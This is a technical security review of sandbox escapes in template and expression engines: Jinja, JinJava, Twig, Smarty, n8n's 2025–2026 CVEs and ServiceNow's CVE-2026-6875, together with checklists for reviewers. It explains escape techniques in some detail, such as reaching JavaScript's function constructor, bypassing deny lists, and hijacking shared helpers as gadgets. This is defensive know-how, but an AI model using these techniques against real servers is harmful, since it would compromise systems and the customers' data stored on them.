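Kettle described the general problem in a Black Hat talk on 5 August 2015, nine years before the ServiceNow chain (conference listing, *Server-Side Template Injection*, 2015). He attacked several popular engines, including two PHP engines, Smarty and Twig, that had special modes for running untrusted templates. Smarty's secure mode had an allow list of functions, but the list did not cover object methods. Twig restricted methods but exempted those of its own template objects, one of which could be used to call other functions, including forbidden ones.

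Kettle also tested CodePen, a website where people write and share small web pages. CodePen removed a list of dangerous words from users' templates, but Kettle still reached the same objects by arranging the words differently. ServiceNow's pattern check failed in much the same way in 2024, because both filters matched particular text and did not check what the text would do.

The documentation for FreeMarker, a Java template engine, advised operators to treat templates as source code and accept them only from trusted staff. In Kettle's view, if an engine's makers do not promote it as safe for untrusted templates, the application's developers are responsible for keeping such templates away from it. Smarty and Twig did offer sandboxes for untrusted templates, and both projects repaired them after his reports.

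In *Room for Escape* (2020), Mirosh and Muñoz approached the question through the applications, studying Microsoft SharePoint and a set of content management systems, which organisations use to edit websites and documents. They found 30 new flaws in more than 20 products and bypassed the template protections of every content management system they examined.

The researchers' most widely useful method did not depend on any particular engine. They searched each template's context, the set of objects an application gives it to work with, for objects that the sandbox did not block. In all ten of the Java-based systems they tested, templates could reach a class loader, the object Java uses to load new code. Access to the object that represents the visitor's web request often increased the number of available objects from a few to dozens. The next section explains how a script gets from a harmless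 object to a dangerous one.

Some of the systems were cloud services on which the researchers had only trial accounts. In an interview with GitHub Security Lab, Muñoz said they had compromised the underlying infrastructure, which could have let them attack other customers. For a vendor that runs many customers' templates on shared machines, this is worse than losing one instance.

Mirosh and Muñoz left Jelly out of their study because it had no sandbox to bypass. An attacker who controlled a Jelly template could run code straight away. ServiceNow had built its pages on Jelly, so it had to supply all the protection itself.

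#### Repairs to Jinja and JinJava

Jinja, often called Jinja2, is a widely used template engine for Python with an optional sandbox. Its changelog, *Changes*, records a series of fixes to how the sandbox handles text formatting. Python's text-formatting function can read the properties of the objects it receives. If the sandbox does not apply its rules to that function too, a template can use it to read properties that the sandbox would otherwise block.

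| Jinja version | Released | What the repair did |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8.1 | 29 December 2016 | Applied the sandbox's rules to text formatting |
| 2.10.1 | 6 April 2019 | Applied them to a closely related formatting function that the earlier repair had missed |
| 3.1.5 | 21 December 2024 | Covered indirect calls, in which a template hands the formatting function to another feature that calls it |
| 3.1.6 | 5 March 2025 | Stopped a filter from fetching the formatting function without the sandbox's check |

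After the first repair, the developers knew that formatting was dangerous, but they took more than eight years to deal with the other ways of reaching it. The last two faults could let whoever wrote a template run any Python code, according to CIRCL's *Jinja has a sandbox breakout through indirect reference to format method* (2024) and NVD's *CVE-2025-27516*. Both faults matter only for applications that run untrusted templates.

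Version 3.1.5 also changed how Jinja handles template names in error messages. OSV's *Jinja has a sandbox breakout through malicious filenames* (2026) describes such a flaw in the compiler, which translates templates into Python. An attacker who controlled both a template's name and its contents could run code whether or not the sandbox was on. The entry is dated July 2026, long after the release.

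JinJava, a Java engine with a similar template language, has a comparable record. Mirosh and Muñoz praised it for keeping templates away from Java's class objects, which describe the program's own code, but found that a template could still get one from inside a list. Its developers fixed that in 2020. GCVE's *jinjava Sandbox Bypass via JavaType-Based Deserialization* (2025) records another escape, from September 2025. A template could use deserialisation, which rebuilds objects from stored text, to obtain objects that the sandbox should have refused.

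Another escape followed in February 2026. MITRE's record, *CVE-2026-25526*, lists 2.7.6 and 2.8.3 as the fixed versions. Mondoo traces part of the fault to the loop instruction, which read objects' properties in its own way, without the restrictions on ordinary access. Jinja's filter had the same fault in 2025. In both engines, the developers had put the restrictions in the code that normally looks up properties, but another feature used different code to look them up.

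A sandbox with a long list of repairs is not necessarily worse than its competitors. Researchers examine popular engines closely, and they may never have examined a project with no published escapes. *Remote Code Execution from SSTI in the Sandbox* (Zhao, Zhang and Yang, 2023) reports 135 new escape bugs, found by an automatic search of seven PHP engines. Kettle named one success, MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, which runs users' code in a version of the Lua language with the dangerous parts removed. His evidence in 2015 was that people did not seem to be compromising Wikipedia. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, since not every compromise becomes public.

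### What to check in a template engine

A reviewer can begin by counting how many times the server processes each page as a template. One pass is best. Even if the engine makes only one pass, another part of the platform may process its output as a template again, for instance when a page becomes the body of an automatic email. If the designers cannot remove the second pass, they should insert visitors' text only in the last one.

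A template can also output a program. GCVE (2026) lists a flaw, published in September 2026, in Amazon's DynamoDB MCP server, a tool that connects AI models to Amazon's database service. Part of the tool generates application code from a description of the data. Specially written table or field names could cause code to run on the machine that later deployed the application. The reviewer should trace generated code to wherever it runs, even if that is another computer.

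Next, the reviewer lists every call to the engine and finds out where each template comes from. It should be a fixed file or a stored template, and the program should never assemble it from a visitor's input. For stored templates, the list should include everyone who can edit them, because permission to edit may amount to permission to run code. Even this list may be too short. Kettle found that ordinary users of Alfresco, a document management system, could not edit templates but could leave a comment that made an administrator's browser install one for them.

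The reviewer should also check that a template receives only the request parameters its author has declared, and that internal values are kept separately so that a visitor cannot set one by guessing its name. In ServiceNow's case, this would have blocked the attack through the page title before the sanitiser or the pattern check ran. The reviewer should also examine every place where an author has switched off escaping. Searching for these is quick, and it is how Kues found the title template.

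The code that checks a template should use the same parser as the code that runs it. It is safest to parse the text once, then check and run the resulting structure. If two programs parse the text separately, a reviewer has to consider every difference between them, which is rarely practical. SharePoint had a strict filter for pages that users had customised and a second checking function for pages in design mode. Mirosh and Muñoz found that SharePoint called the second function with its check on included files turned off. They used this to read a configuration file containing keys that let them run commands on the server.

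No code should change the text after the check. For files, the code should work out the final path, check it, and then open that same path. A later clean-up step can undo the check, as it did on ServiceNow, even though it may look like extra protection.

Finally, the reviewer should check the objects in each template's context, repeating the check for every template because developers often give different templates different objects. A greeting needs only a name, which the application can supply as plain text, and not the whole user record or the web request object. Even an object that looks suitable can give a template more access than it needs. In XWiki, a wiki program, templates received an object for the current page, and it had a function that saved the page with the rights of whoever was viewing it. An ordinary user could write a page that changed itself when an administrator opened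 it. XWiki's developers could not agree on whether this was a bug.

If outsiders must write templates, Kettle considers very simple engines such as Mustache and Python's built-in `Template` the lowest risk. They do little more than fill placeholders. Customers who want calculations in their templates will find this restrictive, so a vendor may have to do the calculations in its own code and pass the results to the template as data.

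Customers of a hosted platform can ask the vendor about each of these points. With the vendor's permission, they can also use a test copy to enter a harmless sum, written in the template language's notation, wherever the platform accepts text. If the page shows the answer, the engine has run the input. An unchanged sum means only that the engine did not run that spelling in that field. ServiceNow's page title would have passed a simple version of this test, because the server made the usual template markers harmless.

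## Checking which objects a script can reach

A formula that receives only an employee's name may still be able to take over the server. In languages such as JavaScript and Python, even a piece of text is an object with links to other objects, and some of those links eventually lead to an object that can create code.

In JavaScript, every piece of text has functions, such as one that converts it to capitals. Each function links to its constructor, the built-in that makes functions. This constructor can turn any text it receives into a new function, so a script can usually reach something as powerful as Python's `exec` within two or three property reads. *CVE-2026-25049 Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE in n8n* (Staicu, 2026), written for the security firm Endor Labs, shows that a script can start from just an empty object.

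Python has similar links. A value leads to its type, and an error leads to the program's state at the point where it occurred, including the built-in functions available there. New versions of a language can add more links. Since Python 3.10, for example, an error about a missing property has carried a reference to the object the code was inspecting. This reference helped Nehorai escape n8n's Python sandbox (*Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, JFrog, 2026).

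Debuggers, test tools and libraries that save objects to disk need these links to find out what type a value has and what it can do. Removing the links would break the platform's own code, so a sandbox that shares an interpreter with the platform has to stop scripts from following them while still letting other code do so.

### Counting what is reachable

The problem is easier to reason about as a graph in which each object is a point and each property a script may read is an arrow from one object to another. A script starts with the objects the platform exposes to it, including global names, which any code can use. An escape is a path of arrows from one of these objects to an object that can create code.

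Suppose a platform lets managers write formulas about leave requests in an invented language. A formula starts with one object, `request`, and reads properties with a dot. There are eight objects and eleven arrows:

```
request       .name   -> name
              .days   -> days
              .engine -> code maker
              .type   -> record type
name          .length -> length
              .type   -> text type
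days          .type   -> number type
length        .type   -> number type
record type   .type   -> code maker
text type     .type   -> code maker
number type   .type   -> code maker
```

To count the objects a formula can reach, a reviewer starts with `request`, adds every object one arrow away, and repeats this from each new object until nothing new turns up. With no rule in place, the first step adds four objects, including the code maker, and the second adds the remaining three, so a formula can reach all eight.

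The designers write a deny list of two names, `type` and `engine`. This removes eight arrows, so a formula can reach only four objects: the request, the name, the number of days and the length of the name. An allow list of three arrows, `request.name`, `request.days` and `name.length`, would let a formula reach the same four objects. On the day the designers write the rule, no test of a formula could tell the two lists apart.

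A year later, a developer makes `kind` work as a second name for `type` on every object, to help customers coming from another product that uses that word. `kind` isn't on the deny list, so a formula can now use it to get from the request to its record type, and from there to the code maker. Under the allow list, formulas still can't use `kind` because nobody has added it.

| Rule | Arrows a formula can use | Objects it can reach | Can it reach the code maker? |
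|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 8 | Yes, in one step |
| Deny `type` and `engine` | 3 | 4 | No |
| The same deny list, after `kind` arrives | 10 | 8 | Yes, in two steps |
| Allow three arrows | 3 | 4 | No |
| The same allow list, after `kind` arrives | 3 | 4 | No |

Real languages have such aliases built in. JavaScript code can read a property with a dot or with brackets, build the property's name at run time, unpack the object into variables, or call a function that takes the property's name as an argument. Whoever maintains a deny list has to know all these forms, including any added to the language later.

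An allow list makes customers wait for the vendor whenever they need something new. A manager who wants the name of the employee's department can't get it until the vendor permits another arrow, and a vendor under pressure may permit too much. Functions need particular care, because calling one can return an object that no arrow in the drawing leads to. If the designers permitted a function that looks up any property by name, both rules would fail. Even a function that returns only plain data may do something harmful while it runs, which the next section covers.

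A real interpreter has thousands of objects, so reviewers need a program that starts inside the sandbox on a test copy and follows references from one object to the next. If it reaches an object that can create code, the sandbox has a hole. If it doesn't, a path may still exist through a function that the program never called or called with the wrong arguments.

### How n8n checked its expressions

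n8n's expressions show how a deny list fares in practice. Until the second half of 2026, n8n by default ran them in its main process and relied on rules about what they could reach.

ServiceNow took the simplest precaution in its script sandbox, which was to switch off the creation of code from text. n8n could not do the same in the process that ran expressions because, according to its version 2.0 notes, expressions work by evaluating text as code. The object that creates code from text had to stay in the graph, so n8n tried to cut the paths to it.

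n8n first replaced dangerous global objects with harmless stand-ins. For example, the real `process` object gives server-side JavaScript access to the operating system, so an expression was supposed to get only a small record with details such as the platform and version. n8n also searched the expression's text for one spelling of a forbidden property.

n8n then parsed the expression into a syntax tree, a structure that breaks code into its grammatical parts, such as "read this property of that object". Checking the tree is more reliable than searching the text, because spaces and line breaks don't affect the tree. n8n rewrote global names in the tree so that they referred to the stand-ins, and refused any property whose name was on a deny list. If a property's name would be known only when the expression ran, n8n was supposed to add a call to a function that checked the name then. It then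 turned the tree back into code and ran it.

In the graph, the stand-ins limited where a script could start, and the deny list removed arrows. Çelik's *n8n RCE(s)* reports that the deny list held only four names before the series of escapes described here and seven after the first repair.

### Four escapes in ten weeks

#### CVE-2025-68613

In the first of these flaws, the starting point was `this`. In JavaScript, `this` inside a function normally refers to the object on which the code called the function. If there is no such object, `this` can refer to the global object, which holds all the global names. n8n's checks did not cover an expression that defined an ordinary function and called it immediately. Inside that function, `this` referred to the real global object, so the expression could reach the real `process` instead of the stand-in.

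The security researcher Fatih Çelik found the flaw, and GCVE (2025) dates its publication to 19 December 2025. Rapid7 (2025) lists versions from 0.211.0 onward as affected, with fixes in 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0. n8n rewrote functions of this kind to make `this` refer to a nearly empty object, and added three property names to the deny list. This stopped the original attack, but Çelik soon found another.

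#### CVE-2026-25049

This number covers several ways of naming a property that n8n's check missed. One was the template literal, text in backticks that can contain parts for JavaScript to fill in. n8n checked names in ordinary quotation marks straight away and left names computed later for the runtime function to check. To avoid checking anything twice, the code for computed names skipped every kind of syntax whose internal label ended in "Literal". Template literals have such a label but are not ordinary quoted text, so neither check covered them.

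In *n8n Sandbox Escape*, written for Pillar Security, Cohen (2026) describes finding the gap and reporting it on 21 December. n8n deployed a fix on 23 December. The next day Cohen got around it with a built-in function that defines a property and takes the property's name as an argument. n8n's check covered property reads but not the arguments that expressions passed to functions.

Çelik tested a repair that sent a property read to the runtime function whenever the check did not recognise it. This was sensible because unfamiliar syntax no longer passed by default. But n8n handled destructuring, which unpacks an object's properties into variables, in separate code. When that code could not work out a property's name, it let the expression through.

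Staicu found a flaw in the function that checked property names against the deny list. The developers had declared in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type labels, that the function would receive only text. But TypeScript checks those labels only when developers build the program, not when it runs. An attacker could therefore supply a value that matched nothing on the list because it was not text. JavaScript then converted that value into a forbidden name when it looked up the property.

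MITRE's *n8n Has an Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE* (2026) is dated 4 February. According to The Hacker News (2026), n8n credited as many as ten researchers, including Çelik, Staicu and Cohen. Many people found ways past the same check within weeks, which suggests that the gaps were not especially obscure.

The sources disagree about which release was safe. Cohen recommended 2.4.0, which closed the routes that Pillar Security had reported, while n8n lists 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.2. Someone who installed 2.4.0 could still have been exposed to the routes that others had found.

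#### CVE-2026-1470

This flaw's record is dated 27 January, a week before the one above (GCVE, 2026). Nehorai found it in n8n's handling of JavaScript's `with` statement, which lets code use an object's properties as though they were ordinary variables. Language guides have long discouraged the statement because it makes programs confusing to read, and n8n's developers had overlooked it. Their check refused a forbidden name after a dot or in brackets. Inside a `with` statement, the same name could stand alone, so the check treated it as a variable while JavaScript treated it as a property.

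In the toy graph, this is an arrow whose label the rule cannot match. Parsing the expression did not help. The syntax tree was correct, but it could not show whether the name was a variable or a property, because that depended on an object that existed only when the expression ran.

#### CVE-2026-27577

n8n's January release, 2.4.0, contained nine security fixes. On 7 February Cohen's team found an escape that none of them affected, because it happened at an earlier stage. Cohen (2026), in *Zero Click Unauthenticated RCE in n8n*, traces it to the code that replaced global names with references to the stand-ins. That code decided what to do with a name according to the syntax around it, and it had cases for more than 130 kinds of syntax. About 30 of them changed the name, and the rest deliberately left it alone.

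The code had no case for spread syntax, which copies the contents of one object into another. It did nothing with syntax it didn't list, so a global name in a spread still referred to the real object. TypeScript could have warned the developers about a missing case, but `ast-types`, a separate library that described JavaScript's syntax, omitted spread from the relevant groups.

OSV's *GHSA-vpcf-gvg4-6qwr* (2026) dates the flaw to 25 February and scores it 9.9 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.4 under CVSS 4.0. Both scores are for the same attack, so scores from different CVSS versions are not directly comparable. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting n8n-workflow package* (2026) credits five people.

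| Flaw | Published | Score | Fixed in | Found by | Language form the check missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | 19 December 2025 | Critical | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 | Çelik | `this` in an ordinary function |
| CVE-2026-25049 | 4 February 2026 | 9.4 from n8n, 10.0 from Cohen | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.2 | As many as ten people | Template literals, destructuring, names passed to functions, names that are not text |
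| CVE-2026-1470 | 27 January 2026 | 9.9 | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 | Nehorai | The `with` statement |
| CVE-2026-27577 | 25 February 2026 | 9.9 or 9.4 | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 | Five people, including Cohen | Spread syntax |

### What the login requirement was worth

All four flaws required a logged-in user with permission to create or edit workflows, but some of the publicity obscured this. The summary under the headline of Staicu's article refers to unauthenticated users, which contradicts the article itself. Cohen's score of 10.0 is possible under CVSS 3.1 only for attacks that need no account, so it does not fit Cohen's own description.

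The login requirement limited who could attack, but an attacker needed to log in only to plant the expression. The Hacker News reports that the firm SecureLayer7 described a workflow that starts when anyone on the internet calls its public address, so once someone has planted the expression, a person who has not logged in can trigger it. The person who plants it may not know they are doing so, because n8n users share workflow templates, and Cohen warns that an employee who imports one could bring in someone else's sandbox escape.

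On n8n's hosted service, the attacker could be another customer. Cohen's first escape worked there and reached internal services, including one that managed secrets. n8n had blocked some further steps. Cohen doesn't report reading other customers' data but considered it possible. n8n replaced its secrets on the day it deployed the first fix.

Attackers no longer needed to log in if they combined an escape with a route open to guests. Cohen published one such route, CVE-2026-27493 in n8n's public forms, together with the spread flaw. When a form with several steps displayed a visitor's name, for example in a thank-you message, n8n inserted the name and then searched the finished page for expressions, the same fault as in the template engines of the previous section. A visitor could therefore enter an expression as a name and, through the spread flaw, run commands on the host. Cohen's team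 counted more than 50,000 public forms that might be vulnerable, but could not tell from the scan how many displayed visitors' input in this way.

n8n repaired the forms by removing the second pass. Repairing only the sandbox would have left guests able to run expressions, read whatever data expressions could see, and wait for the next escape. A platform's own rating of an escape as "login required" depends on the routes known at the time, so defenders should not treat it as a fixed property of the sandbox.

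GCVE marks CVE-2025-68613 as part of CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, so attackers have used at least one of the four even though it requires a login.

### The case for syntax checks

Syntax checks run inside the platform's own process, so they add little delay and need no extra servers. Starting a separate process for each expression would be slow, since a workflow may contain dozens. Syntax checks also leave most of the language available, so customers' existing expressions usually keep working. Developers can fix flaws in the checks quickly, as n8n did within two days of Cohen's first report.

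These checks can also stop forms of attack that their developers know about. The repairs generally blocked the expressions that researchers had reported, which helps somewhat against attackers who copy published examples. They did much worse against forms that nobody had reported yet. Cohen bypassed the December fix in a day and the January fixes within weeks. After the February repair, the next published escape came in July.

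That longer gap could equally mean that fewer people were looking or that the check was improving, but two escapes in July make the second explanation hard to believe. One bypassed the check on computed property names. Corgea's *n8n* lists it as CVE-2026-65591, with fixes in 1.123.64, 2.29.8 and 2.30.1. Security Joes, a security firm, found the other on 14 July while testing the February fix.

Security Joes combined two gaps, according to The Hacker News (2026). The code that replaced global names did not replace them in the body of a short arrow function, a compact way of writing a function. The property check still did not examine names that an expression passed to certain built-in functions. Cohen had published a list of such functions in February that included the family used in July. "Neither alone is sufficient. Neither was covered by tests," Security Joes' researchers said of the gaps.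 n8n rated the flaw 8.7 and fixed it on 22 July in versions 2.31.5 and 2.32.1.

The July flaw also shows why listing every kind of syntax is not enough. Spread syntax had been missing from the list, so rejecting anything unlisted would have stopped it. Arrow functions were on the list, but a developer had classed them as needing no change. An allow list would probably have included them too, since many people use them in expressions.

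Two flaws published on 8 September arose instead because the check shared an environment with the code it was checking. A script that can change objects as well as read them can add arrows to the graph or interfere with the rule itself. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026) describes how an expression could define something with the same name as n8n's checking function, so that n8n's own code called the replacement. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) describes an expression that replaced a built-in function n8n used when writing out code for later expressions.

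Based on these cases, a reviewer should confirm that the checker refuses syntax it doesn't recognise, and count how many separate pieces of code decide whether a property is safe. n8n had different code for property reads and destructuring, and a repair to one did not reach the other. The reviewer should also find every permitted function that accepts a property's name, try names that are not text, and make sure that scripts cannot alter any function the checker uses. The reviewer should repeat these checks when the platform moves to a new version of its language.

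A checker that passes such a review is useful as one layer of defence, but n8n's record gives little reason to trust a syntax check as the only barrier between untrusted JavaScript and a server that stores many credentials. Cohen and Nehorai, who each escaped n8n's checks, both advise against relying on such a check alone. Cohen recommends running the code in an isolated environment, and Nehorai recommends giving it as few privileges as possible.

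### What n8n has changed

n8n has since stopped relying on syntax checks alone. According to n8n's *Expression engine*, the server now runs expressions by default in a separate isolate of V8, the program that executes JavaScript in n8n's server. An isolate has its own memory and its own set of objects. This became the default in version 2.35.0, and in 1.123.73 for customers still on the 1.x series. n8n has deprecated the old engine, which it describes as running expressions without isolation, and plans to remove it.

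An expression that reaches a code maker inside the isolate can create code only there. To escape and affect the server, it also needs an arrow across the boundary, and there should be very few of those. n8n has also kept the older protection. Socket's *@n8n/expression-runtime* lists Tournament, the library that parses and rewrites expressions, as part of the new engine.

An expression can still reach objects outside its isolate when data crosses the boundary. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) records a flaw from July in the way n8n's new engine fetched items from a list. The flaw gave an expression a reference to one of the server's own built-in objects, which a logged-in user could alter to make n8n stop working. The entry mentions no code execution, so the damage was smaller than in the earlier cases.

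n8n also offers something close to the toy allow list. From version 2.43.0, operators can let the server evaluate simple expressions directly if they use only a fixed set of operations, such as reading a field or comparing two values. Everything else goes to the usual engine. The option is off by default. Version 2.46.0 added a way to run a sample of expressions by both methods and report any differences, which suggests that n8n is being careful about compatibility before it makes the change more widely.

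Operators should check which expression engine is in use, because upgrading does not override an earlier setting. `N8N_EXPRESSION_ENGINE` should be set to `vm`, and installations that split work across several processes need this setting on each one. The installed version should also include the September fixes, which are in 1.123.76, 2.37.7 and 2.38.2.

The editor separately evaluates expressions in the user's browser to show a preview, and it still uses the old engine by default. One of the September flaws let a user store an expression that ran JavaScript in a colleague's browser. From version 2.41.0, operators can choose an isolated engine for the editor too, and n8n strongly recommends it.

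## Checking the trusted code that a sandboxed script can call

A sandboxed script that can reach only harmless objects may still do damage by calling a function with more power than the script has. Platforms provide such functions on purpose. For example, a filter that lists tasks for "my groups" needs to know the user's groups, so the platform looks them up in its own code and lets the filter call that code. This kind of code is a trusted library, which a sandboxed script may call but which runs without the sandbox's restrictions. ServiceNow calls its trusted libraries "script includes".

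### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also let the compiler write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the same directory held the billing records. When a customer entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills with its debugging output.

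The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which are references that carry permission with them. The customer gives the compiler a capability for a file they can already write to, instead of just a file name, and the compiler uses that permission to write there.

Karp (2019), in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, suggests a quick test. Alice calls Bob's service and tells it to use Carol's service. If Bob can't use Carol's service with Alice's permissions, the design is vulnerable. On a workflow platform, Alice is the sandboxed script, Bob is the library and Carol might be the personnel table. Karp expects developers to respond by letting Bob log in as Alice, but objects that this gives Bob far more power than the job needs.

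Karp's test covers what a caller passes to a service. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) defines confused deputy attacks formally and relates them to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted actions. An attacker can also influence trusted code without passing it anything, by altering an object that the code uses, and the ServiceNow escape depended on this.

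### A library that calls a shared helper

Suppose the leave-request platform from the previous section has a trusted library for printing name badges. The library calls a small helper function from a toolbox that every script on the platform shares:

```
shared toolbox:
    tools.tidy(text)       removes extra spaces

trusted library "badges":
    print_badge(name):
        label = tools.tidy(name)
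        send label to the printer
```

The platform also has a function called `delete_record`. A restricted script may mention it, but the server runs it only if a trusted library makes the call. Someone submits this restricted script:

```
tools.tidy = delete_record
print_badge("Ana")
```

The first line only changes which function the name `tools.tidy` refers to. The second line makes a call that the sandbox permits. The library then calls `tools.tidy("Ana")` as usual, which now runs `delete_record("Ana")`. The server deletes Ana's record because the call came from a trusted library.

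`print_badge` has become a gadget, legitimate code already in the platform that an attacker can use to do something its author did not intend. A reviewer could read the library many times without finding a mistake. The restricted script also looks harmless, unless the reviewer knows that it shares a toolbox with the library.

The developers respond by making the server refuse any script that uses `=` to change `tools.tidy`. However, an older command in the language, `replace`, can also put a new function in the toolbox, and it has its own code, which never reaches the new check. The table shows how well each repair works.

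| What the developers do | What a restricted script can still do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Change `tools.tidy` with `=` |
| Block `=` for `tools.tidy` | Change it with `replace` |
| Block every way of changing `tools.tidy` | Make the name `tools` refer to a different toolbox |
| Also fix the name `tools` in place | Change any other shared object that some library uses |
| Give trusted libraries a private toolbox | Change its own toolbox, which the libraries don't use |

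### The design decisions behind CVE-2026-6875

The ServiceNow escape began with the short scripts that the platform accepts as query values. ServiceNow's *Enable script sandbox* describes sending such a script in a filter as "legal". These scripts let a company save one filter for "my groups" and use it for every employee.

The feature also worked in queries that developers build in code, which surprised Searchlight Cyber. In these queries, the developer gives the column and the value separately, which is the usual defence against injection because the value can't normally change the structure of the query. This defence held when the researchers tried quotation marks, backslashes and null characters, but it was never meant to stop a value that the platform treats as a script.

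Developers of public pages could therefore reasonably think it was safe to put a visitor's input straight into a query. Searchlight Cyber soon found a page that did this on every version of the platform, with input from visitors who had not logged in.

The researchers' first test script had no visible effect because ServiceNow ran it in the stricter sandbox, which replaces the object that scripts normally use to access the system with a much weaker one. ServiceNow's *Script sandbox evaluator* (2026) lists the blocked methods, including those that read or change system settings and most of those that do date calculations.

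The sandbox's ban on defining functions and creating code from text was essential because, according to Searchlight Cyber, code created that way would have run without the stricter limits.

Libraries consist mostly of function definitions, so they could not work under the same rules. When a sandboxed script requested a library, the server loaded it in a new context without the stricter limits. This was reasonable because the library's text came from ServiceNow or an administrator, not the visitor. Searchlight Cyber looked for an easy way out of the sandbox, a callable library function that would run text supplied by its caller, but found none.

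The library ran under different rules, but it used the same global objects as the visitor's script. To confirm this, the researchers replaced a shared helper with a number and then loaded a library that needed the helper, which failed with an error. The error itself did no harm, but it showed that a script inside the sandbox could change how code outside it behaved.

The server had two more controls on creating code. The first blocked the link from a function to the built-in that makes new functions. It covered the engine's own functions but missed some that came from libraries, so a script could still reach the built-in. The second control prevented the script from using it, because the server allowed new functions only while it was loading a library. Trusted code has to define its functions at some point, and allowing this only during loading is safer than allowing it permanently.

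An attacker therefore needed a library whose own loading code would call the function-maker. Many libraries began with the same few lines of set-up, which passed a shared object to a shared helper. A script that changed both the object and the helper could choose which function the library called and what text that function received. These set-up lines were the gadget that turned the guest's text into a function while the server was loading trusted code, and the new function ran outside the stricter sandbox.

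ServiceNow had frozen the helper function so that a script trying to assign a new value to it would get an error. But JavaScript has another built-in way to redefine a property, and the protection did not cover it.

Someone working on only one part of this system would not easily have seen the danger. The public page's developer had used a structured query, the library developers had written ordinary set-up code, and the sandbox developers had blocked scripts from creating code. To find the flaw, someone had to ask which objects the trusted and less trusted code shared, and whether the less trusted code could change them.

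### Why freezing shared objects is difficult

Searchlight Cyber does not explain why the protection missed the second way of changing the helper. ServiceNow runs its scripts on Rhino, an open source JavaScript engine written in Java. Rhino's history suggests how such a gap could arise.

Every JavaScript program relies on a set of standard objects. Creating them is slow and takes a fair amount of memory, according to Boyd's *Scopes and Contexts*, a page of Rhino's manual. A server that runs many scripts can create one set and share it among them. Each script gets its own scope, which holds its variables, and the engine looks in the shared set for anything it doesn't find in that scope.

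JavaScript allows scripts to add to the standard objects, and often to change or delete their existing contents. Boyd worried that one script might accidentally alter a standard object and stop the library from working for other scripts, causing bugs that are hard to trace. Rhino therefore lets developers "seal" the shared objects against changes. Sealing is useful even if every script comes from a colleague, but a seal that prevents most accidents may not stop an attacker who tries every way around it.

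Rhino's seal is also shallow. According to Boyd, if developers add an object to the shared set and seal only the set, scripts can't replace that object but can still alter its contents. In the toy platform, scripts would be unable to replace `tools` but could still change `tools.tidy`. Developers have to seal each added object separately, and could easily forget one they add years later.

Rhino's developers have not always agreed on what sealing should prevent. In an old bug report, *Any modification of sealed object should throw exception?*, igor pointed out that scripts could not add or delete properties on a sealed object but could still change existing ones. The standard objects, however, became fully read-only when sealed, and igor proposed making all sealed objects fully read-only.

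The GitHub discussion *Should ScriptableObject.sealObject also prevent modifications of parent and prototype* describes another gap. A developer sealed a shared scope to protect it and found that its ordinary properties could no longer be changed, but its links to its parent and prototype still could. When an object lacks a property, the engine looks for it in the prototype, so changing that link can give a supposedly fixed object new contents. The discussion also compared Rhino's seal with JavaScript's own `seal` and `freeze`, which Rhino handles separately. One participant thought nobody left on the project could explain the difference.

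These reports concern the public version of Rhino, and ServiceNow may have modified its copy, so they don't establish the cause of CVE-2026-6875. They do show that a reviewer who is told "the object is sealed" should ask which changes the seal stops.

### The immediate repair and the later patches

Searchlight Cyber reported the escape on 1 April 2026. Within 24 hours, ServiceNow had changed all its hosted instances so that scripts could not modify key JavaScript functions. This was a good emergency measure because it blocked the researchers' method without requiring ServiceNow to rewrite its libraries, and few legitimate scripts are likely to need to redefine such basic functions.

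Its weakness is that someone has to decide which functions are "key". A script may still be able to influence a library that relies on a shared object missing from the list. ServiceNow followed the emergency change with patches for the underlying faults over the next few weeks. Neither Searchlight Cyber nor ServiceNow's public statement, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6875* (2026), describes these patches, so outsiders can't tell whether ServiceNow separated the shared objects or only protected them better.

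The 24-hour repair covered hosted instances. ServiceNow also supplied updates to self-hosted customers and partners, but they had to install them. ServiceNow's *Zurich Patch 9* (2026) dates one release with the fix to 5 May, more than two months before the flaw became public on 13 July. That release contained 292 fixes in all. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-693)* (2026) lists the other fixed releases and was updated on 20 July to mention reports of attacks.

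Every Yokohama, Zurich and Australia release that fixed CVE-2026-6875 was vulnerable to CVE-2026-6876, the separate escape published in August. Lutra Security's *Sandbox Escape in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026) credits Paul Alkemade with finding the newer flaw. ServiceNow rated its attack complexity as low, after rating that of the older flaw as high.

| Release that fixed CVE-2026-6875 | Further update needed for CVE-2026-6876 |
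|---|---|
| Yokohama Patch 12 Hot Fix 1b | Patch 12 Hot Fix 3b |
| Yokohama Patch 13 | Patch 13 Hot Fix 4 |
| Zurich Patch 7b | Patch 7b Hot Fix 3 |
| Zurich Patch 9 | Patch 9 Hot Fix 6 |
| Australia Patch 2 | Patch 2 Hot Fix 3 |

The record does not describe how the second escape worked, so it may not have involved libraries. GCVE's *Sandbox Escape in Now Platform* (2024) lists an earlier escape that guests could use, CVE-2024-8923, which ServiceNow attributed to poor input validation. After three such flaws in under two years, customers should not assume that the latest patch fixed the last one. They can limit what an attacker gains from the next escape by auditing the libraries that sandboxed scripts can call.

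### Listing the callable libraries

The audit starts with a list of every library that a sandboxed script can call. On ServiceNow, these are the script includes with the "Sandbox enabled" box ticked. The list should also include business rules marked "Client callable", because sandboxed scripts can call those too.

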